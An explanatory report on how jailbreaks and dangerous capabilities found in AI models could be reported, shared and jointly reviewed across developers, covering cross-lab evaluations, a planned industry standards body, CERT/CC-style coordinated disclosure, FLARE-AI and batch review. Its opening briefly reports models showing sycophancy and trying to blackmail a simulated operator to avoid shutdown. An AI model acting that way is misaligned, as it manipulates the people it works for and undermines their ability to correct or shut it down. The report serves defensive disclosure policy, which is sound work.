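In the best-known result, from OpenAI's test for false answers, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but gave more wrong answers. The questions were hard and the models could not look anything up, so the rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use. Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model from both companies except o3. It also found that every model at least sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator to avoid being shut down, when the scenario gave it a strong incentive and a clear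 opportunity.

Both reports dealt with misuse. OpenAI found Claude easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's reasoning models, while Anthropic found two OpenAI models more willing than Claude to assist with misuse. These results can both be correct because they concern different OpenAI models and different tests, but neither report shows which company had the better safeguards overall.

Each of the two companies chose its own tests, judged the results and wrote its own conclusions, so the exercise was closer to two separate inspections done at the same time than to a joint review. In a joint review, they would have given all six models the same tests, graded the answers by the same criteria and looked together at the cases where their graders disagreed. The exercise still had one clear advantage over a company's tests of its own products, since a rival has less reason to overlook a problem.

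The exercise also showed that competitors can give each other the access a joint review requires, though that access may not last. Soon after the tests, Anthropic cut off access for a different OpenAI team, alleging a breach of its terms of service. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, told TechCrunch that this had nothing to do with the exercise.

FAR.AI's July 2026 study came closer to a single review because one team tested all four developers' models in the same way. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised third-party evaluators permanent, employee-level access in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). An evaluator with that access at several companies could compare their findings directly if its contracts allowed it.

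### The planned standards body

The idea of a joint standards body became public in July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful models before release, mostly at the industry's expense. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees brokers and investment firms in the United States. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three had started talking before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September.

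On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies intended to set up a safety group without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The group's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that the companies had first wanted a federally supervised body, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration.

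According to these reports, the body is still only planned. OpenAI has confirmed on the record that the three companies are working together, and Hassabis has publicly called for an industry-wide body. The name, launch date and proposed functions come from unnamed sources who spoke to The Information, and Stan notes that her outlet had not verified these details.

*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, is the most detailed summary of that reporting. The body would support outside testing of models before release and set rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also spell out how companies should carry out safety promises they have already made, and decide who is qualified to audit them. The working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself. Some members thought the government's Center for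 AI Standards and Innovation lacked the resources for the job, but the body and the center could duplicate each other's work.

None of these functions amounts to handling findings. Nobody has reported a plan for the body to receive a jailbreak from one company, check whether others already have it and warn those affected. The closest function is incident reporting. *Yapay zekâ devleri yarışta rakip, kontrolde ortak*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Dünya, describes common rules for which incidents count as serious and what information companies would share about them. Its examples include a model that unexpectedly gets into another system and one that shows a dangerous capability. Such rules would cover some findings as well as incidents, but the account is second-hand and the companies have not confirmed it.

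Even if Dünya is right, a rule about what to put in a report does not determine who receives it. The rule could still help whoever matches reports, because reports that record the same details in the same form are easier to compare. After the breaches of summer 2026, for example, a common form with a field for the outside test provider would have quickly shown that all four developers had been using Irregular.

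Membership is also unsettled. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of openly released models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, though the standards might apply to them once their models reached a capability threshold set by the new body. According to ETV Bharat, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should answer for its own products. The body might therefore start without Meta, which belongs to the Forum and had the same testing problem as the three founders.

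Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts the need for rules but objects to who would write them. With dangerous findings, the worry would be that a body collecting reports from the whole industry would learn about weaknesses in the products of its founders' competitors, including those that had no part in running it. The Forum's agreement partly avoids this problem because information goes only to firms that have accepted the same terms, but this also leaves non-members without warnings.

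A person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another organisation, which may not solve the problem. In June, Meserole advised Congress against building new institutions from scratch, and within months three of the Forum's six members were planning one. The new body is supposed to have more power to enforce standards than the Forum does, but no one has said publicly what it could do to a company that ignored them.

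### Agreements with governments

Developers made two further sets of promises relevant to sharing in late 2026. The first is the White House accord on AI, which Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have signed. On 3 December the signatories agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These milestones apply within each company and do not include telling other developers what an auditor finds. The first auditors may well start work before the planned standards body can certify any.

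The signatories of the Paris call for AI safety and security, a non-binding declaration of November 2026, promised to exchange more information and give early warnings of "serious cyber and AI control incidents" (quoted in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). They also agreed to work on a public collection of non-sensitive risk assessments in a standard format. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the content but expected the declaration to fail without regulators to follow it up.

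Ten AI companies had endorsed the declaration, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere, but Google and Meta had not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Mistral and Cohere are not members of the Forum, so the declaration could in principle bring warnings to companies the 2025 agreement leaves out. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft also belong to the Forum, but they could share what they learn there only if its confidentiality rules allow it.

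## How does a finding reach every organisation it affects?

A developer outside the Frontier Model Forum, such as xAI or DeepSeek, needs another way to hear about a jailbreak that works on its model. In software security this usually happens through a referral, in which one organisation passes a finding to another that is affected, better able to judge it or legally responsible for it. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), reduces the process to two questions. Someone who has found a weakness keeps asking what to do with the information and who else to tell, until the answers are "nothing" and "no one". With AI, the second question is often harder, because the discoverer may have tested only two of the many models that could share the weakness.

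### One referral, step by step

Suppose an outside tester has a universal jailbreak that works on two companies' models and has not tried it on any others. The steps below follow CERT/CC's practice with ordinary software. Adjustments for AI are inferences unless a source is named.

The tester starts with CERT/CC's web form, which accepts anonymous reports and has 13 required fields. One question is whether the reporter has already published the flaw or plans to. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need this information to decide what to handle first, but only CERT/CC's and Google's systems collected it, out of the 12 reporting systems in the FLARE-AI study. For flaws in a model's output, Longpre and Appel recommend also reporting how often the harmful output appears, since a jailbreak may not work every time.

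The coordinator then checks whether the report is valid. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, staff try to verify the information and decide whether to take the case. They may decline a valid report because it is not severe enough or they lack the time. For a jailbreak, someone has to run the input several times on a known version of the model, and a specialist has to judge whether the answers would help an attacker. Some checks could be illegal, such as making a controlled substance to prove that a model's recipe works, so the coordinator may have to leave them to a government laboratory.

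A coordinator's decision on a report can also depend on whether it considers one product or all the affected products. The CERT Coordination Center considered the two jailbreaks of 2025 low in severity on their own, but thought an attack was more likely because they affected so many services. A coordinator that had looked at one chatbot at a time might have rejected both reports.

The coordinator next lists the affected parties, starting with the two developers identified in the tester's results. It can add other developers with similar models and ask them to test the jailbreak privately. Each developer may also have customers who build its model into their own products. Longpre and Appel point out that the public often doesn't know about these products, which makes a complete list difficult. Their own list of possible recipients includes suppliers of training data, sites that host models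 and makers of apps. The coordinator should draw up its list early, because parties added late have less time to respond, as happened to X in 2025.

The coordinator also needs a secure contact at each organisation. A general inbox is a poor place to send a working jailbreak, because the coordinator cannot tell who reads it. CERT/CC avoids this problem by notifying the company, which then logs in to a platform called VINCE to read the report and judge whether it is accurate, as its advice to vendors explains. The notification need not contain anything dangerous. AI developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report, so it helps if the coordinator keeps the names of a person on each company's safeguards team and a deputy.

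Each recipient should get only the detail it needs to act. The two developers with confirmed problems need the jailbreak and the transcripts from their own models. Developers who have not yet tested their models need the jailbreak but not their competitors' transcripts. An app maker may need only a warning that a safeguard has failed and the expected date of the fix. Few recipients need the tester's name. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* suggests that a coordinator can relay a report anonymously when a vendor has a history of treating reporters badly.

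An automated reply does not confirm that anyone has read the report, so the coordinator should ask a person at each organisation to confirm receipt and say whether the problem also exists there. The coordinator should also record which version of the report each organisation has. If a software company never answers, CERT/CC warns the firms that build on its product, sends a reminder and publishes anyway, normally aiming to do so 45 days after first trying to make contact. The threat of publication puts less pressure on a silent company when a jailbreak would be dangerous to publish in full, though the coordinator could still announce that a problem exists.

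Finally, the coordinator decides whether to involve a government. This makes most sense when developers cannot deal with the danger alone, as when a model helps people attack power stations, or when only a government agency has the classified knowledge to check a claim about weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that the coordinator notify the relevant government bodies at the same time as the developers.

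### What a coordinator adds

Many referrals don't need a coordinator. A single bug at one company, for example, can be handled without one. In CERT/CC's outline of the disclosure process, the reporter and the vendor normally deal with each other directly and only sometimes involve a coordinator.

A coordinator becomes more useful as the number of companies grows. If three holders each wrote to eight developers, they would send 24 reports, and every developer would have to work out that its three reports described the same finding. With a coordinator, the holders would send three reports and the coordinator would send eight. In 2025, CERT/CC combined two people's jailbreaks in a single notice, which gave all the companies the same account of both.

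A coordinator can also manage the response along a supply chain and help settle disputes, according to CERT/CC's advice on cases with many vendors. AI companies could disagree about many things, including whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability. CERT/CC also warns that an embargo becomes much more likely to fail as more parties join, so the coordinator has a reason to keep the list of recipients short while trying to include every affected organisation.

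### FLARE-AI: one report for several recipients

Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI after comparing 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, drawn from AI developers, security organisations and public databases. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Frontier Model Forum. None of the listed experts came from xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral, whose products were among those affected by the 2025 jailbreaks.

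Of the 12 systems, three let reporters stay anonymous, nine had a route to public disclosure and eight had a process for coordinating with other organisations. The eight include systems run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, yet Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. They recorded whether each organisation had a process for sharing, rather than how often it used one.

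They identified five design problems, and FLARE-AI has a feature to address each of them.

| Problem | Example | FLARE-AI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters can't find the right channel | Many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels | A page that lists 15 reporting systems and explains when to use each |
| Organisations accept and classify different things | Google's security programme accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack | One form for all flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents |
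| Forms collect different details | One OpenAI form has 7 fields and one from the research organisation MITRE has 53 | Six required fields, with further questions that depend on earlier answers |
| Recipients rarely pass reports on | A researcher may have to complete several forms about the same flaw | One submission that can go to several recipients |
| Reporters get little guidance on material that is illegal to possess | Few systems explain what to do with sexual images of children | The form blocks such reports and directs people to the proper authorities |

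A reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which questions come next. The reporter then names the model and describes the problem. FLARE-AI turns the answers into a machine-readable report, in which every piece of information has a label that software can recognise.

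The report is written in JSON-LD, a format that can link those labels to shared definitions. In the paper's example, the entry for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo includes the web address of the model's documentation, so two recipients can tell they are looking at the same model even if their databases list it under different names. FLARE-AI can also convert the report into the formats that CERT/CC and other organisations use.

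FLARE-AI then suggests recipients. It lists the developer of any model named in the report, CERT/CC for a security flaw, and the incident databases for an actual case of harm. The reporter chooses from the list, and FLARE-AI sends the report directly to the recipient's computer system or to an official email address. Reporters can also download the file and send it themselves.

This saves a lot of form-filling, but it does not guarantee that every affected party hears about the flaw. The suggestions depend on which models the reporter names, and some of the academics consulted were unsure whether to select every affected model separately. A reporter who has tested one model may not think of the other seven, or may leave them out, since FLARE-AI gives the reporter the final choice. Flaws that affect many systems are supposed to trigger CERT/CC's multi-vendor process, so much of the work of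 finding the other affected vendors would fall to CERT/CC.

Documented adoption is modest. CERT/CC, MITRE, Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the organisations that helped design the system, and Longpre and colleagues write that several of their partners have committed to connecting to it. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. The paper links to a demonstration version but gives no count of reports delivered or flaws fixed, and Longpre and colleagues leave the effect on reporting rates to future research. In August 2026, a month after the release, Barton-Cooper and Gleave called the project early-stage and noted that it depends on developers choosing to take part.

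### Why reports stop at the first company

Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe three obstacles to reporting jailbreaks. Some companies have no suitable channel, others require secrecy agreements that may stop the reporter from warning anyone else, and companies judge how severe the reported problems in their own products are.

They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from any security programmes they have. xAI directs people to the safety email address from which Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

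Google relies on reporting tools inside its products, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried. Users can mark an answer as unsafe with a thumbs-down button, or submit a legal complaint through a form with a warning that Google may take no action. Users who press the thumbs-down button get no acknowledgement, and neither tool has a place to describe a method that works across many requests. Google's reason is that jailbreaks require long-term work across several disciplines. That would justify refusing to promise a quick fix, but it is a less convincing reason to have no proper channel for reports, since long-term work also needs examples of jailbreaks.

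Companies may also worry about being sued. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a risk could later help someone prove that the developer was negligent. As further evidence that developers worry about liability, they note that in April 2026 OpenAI supported a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm, though it later withdrew its support. This worry could lead a company to ignore reports, but no company is known to have done so for that reason.

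The second obstacle is the wording of the non-disclosure agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's bug-bounty programmes, which pay for reports of weapons-related jailbreaks. Anthropic's terms, as quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, forbid disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the programme without express consent, and OpenAI's cover all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

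Under either set of terms, a coordinator could not safely assume it was free to receive the tester's report. The agreements help keep a jailbreak from attackers until the developer has fixed it, but a short exception for private warnings to other affected developers would not defeat that purpose.

Anthropic has already written such an exception for its newer programme on cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which requires no non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference, since Anthropic set up the programme after the US government had cut off access to the model. Another possible reason is that instructions for a biological weapon remain dangerous after a company has fixed its chatbot, whereas a software company can often patch the weakness that a cyberattack exploits. This would justify keeping harmful biological output secret for longer, but not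 leaving a second developer uninformed.

Strict terms may also keep good testers away. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug-bounty programme, has asked why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many people who find jailbreaks post them on X instead. Anthropic has written that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

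The third obstacle is that developers rate the severity of flaws in their own models. They like to announce that their models have withstood outside attacks, so they have a reason to rate a successful jailbreak as minor. A low rating can also end the referral, because a company that considers a problem trivial is unlikely to warn anyone else. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many leading developers. He and Barton-Cooper say that companies still dispute its severity ratings, decide alone when to update their safeguards and do not guarantee that they will act. A common rating scale for cyber jailbreaks has begun to emerge.

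Much of this account comes from the two authors' own experience, and FAR.AI would probably benefit from more outside testing. The terms of the bounty programmes are stronger evidence because the companies published them and cannot dismiss them as one researcher's bad luck.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to change those terms now to let researchers notify governments and other affected companies, and describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. In the longer term, they propose an independent coordinator for jailbreaks. It would check the identity of people who submit reports, grade each report against one standard with the help of outside specialists, and notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time. After the embargo, it would help the researcher publish and pay them a reward funded by the developers.

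The coordinator would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. These figures would be very useful to the public, but they might discourage the companies with the worst results from joining, and the coordinator would depend on those companies for its reward money.

### Sending dangerous capabilities to government

A report of a dangerous capability needs to reach more organisations than a report of a jailbreak, because the model's developer may have nothing to patch. The people who can reduce the danger may work at a water company, a hospital or a firm that makes DNA to order. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a system for reaching these people before the capability became widely known. The proposal was developed through interviews with 66 experts from government, industry,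 universities and other organisations.

The system has three roles. Finders, such as developers and outside evaluators, discover a capability. A coordinator, preferably inside the US government, receives the evidence and decides which reports matter. It sends those to defenders, meaning the agencies, AI companies and others that can respond to the threat.

In one of the proposal's hypothetical scenarios, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure by itself. The developer tells the coordinator, which passes the report to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agency repeats the test and alerts the National Security Council while the developer tightens security around the model. The agency and the developer then use the model to find and fix weaknesses. They finish in time because an adversary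 doesn't gain a similar capability for another year.

A separate working group would handle each kind of threat. O'Brien and colleagues tentatively suggest the Department of Health and Human Services as the lead for biological weapons, for instance, and the National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear ones. The coordinator could send a batch of reports to a whole group, so each agency would know who else was working on the problem. Some capabilities, such as a model's ability to operate without human control, don't clearly fall to any agency, and the coordinator would have to handle reports of those itself.

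The plan is less clear about other developers. O'Brien and colleagues expect defenders to check whether competing companies' models pose the same danger, but they also want to assure the reporting company that its information won't reach competitors without authorisation. Both are possible if the coordinator asks other developers to run a particular test without saying whose model prompted it. With only five to ten companies at the frontier, though, competitors might guess whose model it was.

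The proposal was also limited to American companies, law and government, as the summary of *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* acknowledges. A Chinese or French developer with the same capability would need another arrangement.

In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues proposed that Congress strengthen reporting duties that rested on a 2023 executive order, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The US AI Safety Institute, one of the four places they suggested for the coordinator, has become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Developers' voluntary arrangements with the government give officials some of the information the proposal was meant to provide, but they don't create the single reporting point it described. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still arguing for a coordinator for jailbreaks. Agencies may have adopted parts of the 2024 proposal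 without announcing it.

The four designs differ mainly in what they cover and who does the checking.

| Design | Findings covered | Who checks or sorts them | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure Coordination Center (Longpre and Appel) | AI flaws in general | The center | Proposed in 2025 |
| Government coordinator (O’Brien and colleagues) | Dangerous capabilities | The coordinator sorts them and agencies verify them | Proposed in 2024 |
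| Independent coordinator (Barton-Cooper and Gleave) | Jailbreaks | The coordinator, with outside specialists | Proposed in August 2026 |
| FLARE-AI (Longpre and colleagues) | AI flaws and incidents in general | Each recipient | Released in July 2026, with little documented use |

### Would a coordinator become a bottleneck?

O'Brien and colleagues estimated that a government coordinator would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. If each person worked 220 days a year and did nothing else, the office would have 33 person-days for each report at the lower volume and 3.3 at the higher one. Three days might be enough to read a report from a known evaluator and send it to the right agency, but probably not to reproduce a complicated result, find every affected developer and persuade each of them to reply.

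Jailbreak reports could outnumber the reports of dangerous capabilities that the 2024 estimate covered. If FAR.AI had filed a separate report for each of the 385 handmade jailbreaks that were universal on Grok 4.5, that one study would have produced more than a third as many reports as the estimate's highest annual figure. CERT/CC already turns down some valid reports because it lacks resources.

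A coordinator could reduce the delay by giving priority to reporters with a good record, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. But an unknown researcher with a serious finding would then wait longest, and unknown researchers have the fewest other ways of reaching a developer. A better safeguard is to keep other routes open besides the coordinator. O'Brien and colleagues describe their system as a minimum that leaves companies free to contact agencies or one another directly. Similarly, the tester in the example could warn the two developers immediately and leave the coordinator to look for the rest. The coordinator could also forward an urgent report before grading it, with a note that nobody has verified it yet.

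### Would it attract thieves?

A collection of reports on unfixed weaknesses in every major AI model would be valuable to criminals and foreign intelligence services. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that gathering reports in one place creates a target, and O'Brien and colleagues found that companies already worried about government leaks of their trade secrets. The 2024 proposal would therefore keep model designs, training data and training methods out of the reports. It would still collect full test results and the location of the computers used for training, which a thief would also want.

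According to its designers, FLARE-AI avoids a central archive by letting reporters create a report without storing it on a server. But the paper's technical appendix also describes ways for recipients to search for past reports and download them in bulk, which would require somebody to store the reports.

Doing without an archive also leaves a copy of each report with every recipient. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking a given report. The chance of a leak would then be 1% with one recipient, about 8% with eight and about 26% with thirty. A break-in at a central coordinator might be less likely than a leak from any of thirty recipients, but it could expose every report at once.

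The risk from a theft depends heavily on what the coordinator keeps. To match reports and contact the right people, it needs to know roughly what kind of weakness each report describes, which models it affects and who holds the evidence. It needs the working jailbreak only while it checks the report and passes it on. After that, it could delete its copy and refer any developer that joins the case later to one that already has the details. A thief would then get a sensitive list of which models had problems, but not the working jailbreaks.

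## How can overlapping findings be reviewed once, as a batch?

No AI developer appears to have published a procedure for reviewing dangerous findings jointly with its competitors, though developers have described sharing information. For example, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum (2026) covers developers pooling what they know about particular risks and informally briefing governments on new capabilities. But companies that share their files can still review the same jailbreak separately and get different results.

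In a batch review, the holders judge related or overlapping findings together under one set of criteria. The proposed procedure below combines practices from software security, physics and medical research. The holders match their reports, merge duplicates into one record and group related records. They then choose a lead reviewer for each group, whose result the other holders can rely on or challenge, and record the decision for later cases. Other fields have used most of these steps for years, but there is no public record of anyone trying the whole sequence on AI findings.

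### What joint review saves

Suppose that developers A, B and C hold 40, 30 and 20 findings. A and B have 10 in common, A and C have 6, and B and C have 5. Each of those figures includes 3 findings that all three developers hold. (The numbers are invented.)

The three lists contain 90 reports. The 3 findings on all three lists appear three times in that total and three times in the 21 overlaps between pairs, so subtracting the overlaps removes them entirely. Adding them back gives 90 − 21 + 3 = 72 distinct findings.

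| Held by | Findings | Separate reviews | Joint reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| Exactly two developers | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| All three developers | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Total | 72 | 90 | 72 |

Joint review avoids 18 reviews, a fifth of the total, but matching reports takes time. If a full review takes two days, joint review saves time overall only if matching takes less than about three hours per report.

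The gain in consistency may matter more. Fifteen findings have more than one holder, and separate reviews of any of them could lead to conflicting decisions. If one holder publishes, everyone is exposed even if the others withhold. If each reviewer independently has a 10% chance of choosing wrongly between publishing and withholding, two reviewers will disagree 18% of the time and three will disagree 27% of the time. Developers would then make conflicting decisions on about 3 of the 15 findings.

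The developers could get these benefits without handing over all 72 findings. Once they have matched their lists, each could review its own unshared findings, and only the 15 shared ones would go to a joint reviewer. Fifteen joint reviews would replace 33 separate ones, saving the same 18 reviews. But nobody would see how one company's unshared findings relate to another's.

### Matching reports without revealing them

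A developer may not want to show a competitor 40 unpublished weaknesses just to learn that both have found 10 of them. Cryptography can partly solve this problem.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. The same text always produces the same string, and nobody can practically recover the text from the string. Two developers could therefore hash all their reports and compare the strings. However, anyone who can guess a text can hash the guess and look for a match.

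A hash commitment prevents guessing by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it. The holder publishes the resulting string and can later reveal the text and the number to prove it had the finding on the date of publication. This could settle an argument about who discovered a jailbreak first. A commitment doesn't help match findings, because two developers would pick different random numbers and get different strings for the same text.

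Private set intersection lets two organisations learn which items they share without revealing the others. In one common version, each developer converts every report into a number, h, and raises it to a secret power, using a type of arithmetic in which nobody can practically work out the power afterwards. Developer A sends hᵃ to developer B, which raises it to its own secret power to get hᵃᵇ. B sends hᵇ to A, which raises it to A's power to get hᵇᵃ. The order of the powers makes no difference, so a report on both lists produces the same final number, and A and B can find matches by comparing these numbers.

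In the example, A would learn which 10 of its findings B also holds. A second run, with C, would identify the 6 that C also holds. Any finding that appeared in both runs would be one of the 3 that all the developers hold.

In these basic forms, hashing and private set intersection can only match identical texts, such as the same file sent by an outside researcher to two companies. But people who discover a jailbreak independently will describe it in their own words, and changing even one word produces a different hash. Exact matching might well miss all 21 overlaps in the example.

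Developers could instead describe each finding with labels from a common list, covering the type of harm, the safeguard that failed and the techniques involved. A list like FAR.AI's 67 basic techniques could supply some of the labels. But labels are easy to guess, even when hashed. There are only 47,905 ways to choose three techniques from 67, and an ordinary laptop could hash every combination almost instantly. Private set intersection prevents this method of guessing, but a dishonest participant could still enter guesses as its own findings, so the developers would need to limit the number of entries and let somebody audit them.

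Labels are also imprecise. Two testers may label the same jailbreak differently, and two jailbreaks with the same labels may need different defences, so someone has to read the reports to confirm the likely matches that labels produce. The three developers' lists contain 2,600 possible pairs of reports from different companies, of which 21 are real matches. If the labels narrowed these to 100 pairs, a coordinator could read both reports in each and tell the developers which pairs match. The developers would still have to trust the coordinator, but it would see far fewer of their reports.

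Some hospitals use a much simpler system. An abstract from PRIM&R, an American research-ethics association, describes a consortium with a searchable database of approved clinical trials. When a new application arrives, staff check whether another member has already approved the same trial. The consortium doesn't need cryptography because its members can let each other see which trials are under way.

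### Merging and splitting records

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives each publicly disclosed software vulnerability an identifier, so that people know they are discussing the same one. It authorises several kinds of organisation, many of them software makers, to assign identifiers under its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August.

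The main test is whether someone could fix one problem without fixing the other. When a weakness appears in several products, it also matters under the rules whether the products share the faulty code. The right-hand column of the table is an inference about how the rules apply to AI.

| Situation | CVE rule | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Two problems have separate fixes | Separate identifiers | Two jailbreaks that need different defences have separate records |
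| It is unclear whether the fixes are separate | One identifier | Two similar jailbreaks share a record until someone finds a difference |
| Several products share the faulty code | One identifier | Apps that use the same model share a record |
| Products don't share the code, or it is unclear whether they do | Separate identifiers | Two developers' models have separate records, even if the same jailbreak works on both |

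The last rule makes sense for tracking repairs, because each developer has to fix its own model, but it doesn't suit a joint review. Under that rule, most of the eight services affected by the 2025 jailbreaks would probably have needed their own records, and reviewers could have had to judge the same text repeatedly.

A batch review could use two types of record. One would describe the finding, the evidence for it, and the decision on whether to publish. Linked records would cover the flaw in each affected model and the progress of the repair. Reviewers would judge the danger of the information once, and each developer would still be responsible for its own fix.

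CERT/CC's *Case Splitting and Merging* describes a similar practice for software vulnerabilities. A coordinator may split a case when one vulnerability affects products that get their fixes from different suppliers, and merge two cases when independent reports describe the same vulnerability. CERT/CC considers merging relatively rare. It may be more common with AI, since many of FAR.AI's jailbreaks worked on two companies' models.

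The CVE rules may not cover every jailbreak. They advise against counting the bypass of an inherently imperfect detection method as a vulnerability unless, for example, the method is fundamentally ineffective. An organisation could cite this guidance to refuse an identifier for a jailbreak that gets past a filter, but the rules forbid refusing one solely because the product uses AI.

The rules on duplicates are more directly useful. An organisation that assigns identifiers should ask whether the requester has already requested one elsewhere and, if so, coordinate with whoever received that request. If two published records are the same, it can merge them and must withdraw the redundant one. When choosing which to keep, it should consider when each appeared and how widely people use it. It can also split a record later.

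For AI findings, the merged record should keep every original report and the name of each discoverer who wants credit. One report may include a detail the others lack, such as a version on which a jailbreak fails, and reviewers will need the originals to separate the reports if they were merged by mistake.

Merging two different findings by mistake is usually worse than missing a duplicate. A missed duplicate leads to an extra review and possibly a conflicting decision. After a mistaken merger, a developer may fix one weakness and close the record while the other remains. Reviewers who are unsure should therefore keep the records separate and link them, even though the CVE default is to assign a single identifier when it is unclear whether two problems have separate fixes.

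If AI systems do raise the rate of rediscovery, software maintainers will also receive more duplicate reports, often worded differently. To allow for heavy workloads, the CVE rules let the organisations that assign identifiers as a last resort save effort by, for instance, not notifying some software makers. With dangerous findings, it would be better to save effort by matching reports as they arrive, before a specialist spends time on any of them.

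### Grouping related findings

Related findings may be worth reviewing together even if they aren't duplicates. Reviewers can judge ten similar jailbreaks more consistently side by side than months apart, and two findings that look harmless separately may be dangerous in combination.

American physicists had this problem in 1940. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Louis Turner of Princeton wrote a paper predicting the element now called plutonium and its importance for atomic energy. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had campaigned for secrecy, persuaded Turner to delay publication. In June, *Physical Review* published a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the process Turner predicted. McMillan and Abelson had not seen the connection with nuclear fission, but someone who had read both papers probably would have.

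An AI developer could make the same mistake by publishing a partial jailbreak without knowing that a competitor holds the missing part.

### The physicists' review committee

In 1939 Szilard and his colleagues tried to keep fission research secret by asking laboratories in several countries to delay publication, and many agreed. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. According to Weart, the group believed in open science, doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement, and feared losing credit and funding to whoever published first. A mistaken press release also gave the group the impression that Americans had already announced a similar result.

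Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then proposed a committee to review papers for the journals. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, dates the proposal to April 1940, while Weart dates it to around the beginning of June. The National Research Council, which advised the government on science, set up a committee for all fields of possible military interest, and Breit led its subcommittee on uranium.

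When an editor was unsure about publishing a uranium paper, the journal sent it to Breit, either directly or through the main committee's chairman. Breit usually mailed copies to every subcommittee member, gathered their opinions and told the editor the outcome. The subcommittee let harmless papers through and circulated sensitive ones only to a few researchers. Within a year, 237 journals were cooperating with the main committee, according to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*.

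Although the arrangement was voluntary, Smyth considered it very successful in preventing publication. It avoided some of the problems of 1939 because papers already had to pass through journal editors, so laboratories no longer had to negotiate with each other. Breit also told the editors that he expected the papers to appear eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Many were published after the war. APS News (2024) reports that the April 1946 issue of *Physical Review* included papers on the discovery of plutonium.

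The war also helped the committee. France was falling to Germany, and scientists who would have objected six months earlier now accepted censorship. The committee covered only American journals, and its workload soon dropped to almost nothing because most physicists had moved into war research. Its success is therefore weak evidence of how such a group would cope with hundreds of reports a year. AI developers can also publish on their own websites, where no editor can stop them, so a joint reviewer would have authority only if the developers agreed to it beforehand.

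### Choosing a lead reviewer

Breit's subcommittee sent most papers to all its members, which would be slow for a large batch. The three developers in the example could instead give each group of related findings to one lead reviewer. A government laboratory might review the weapons findings, and an outside evaluator the jailbreaks.

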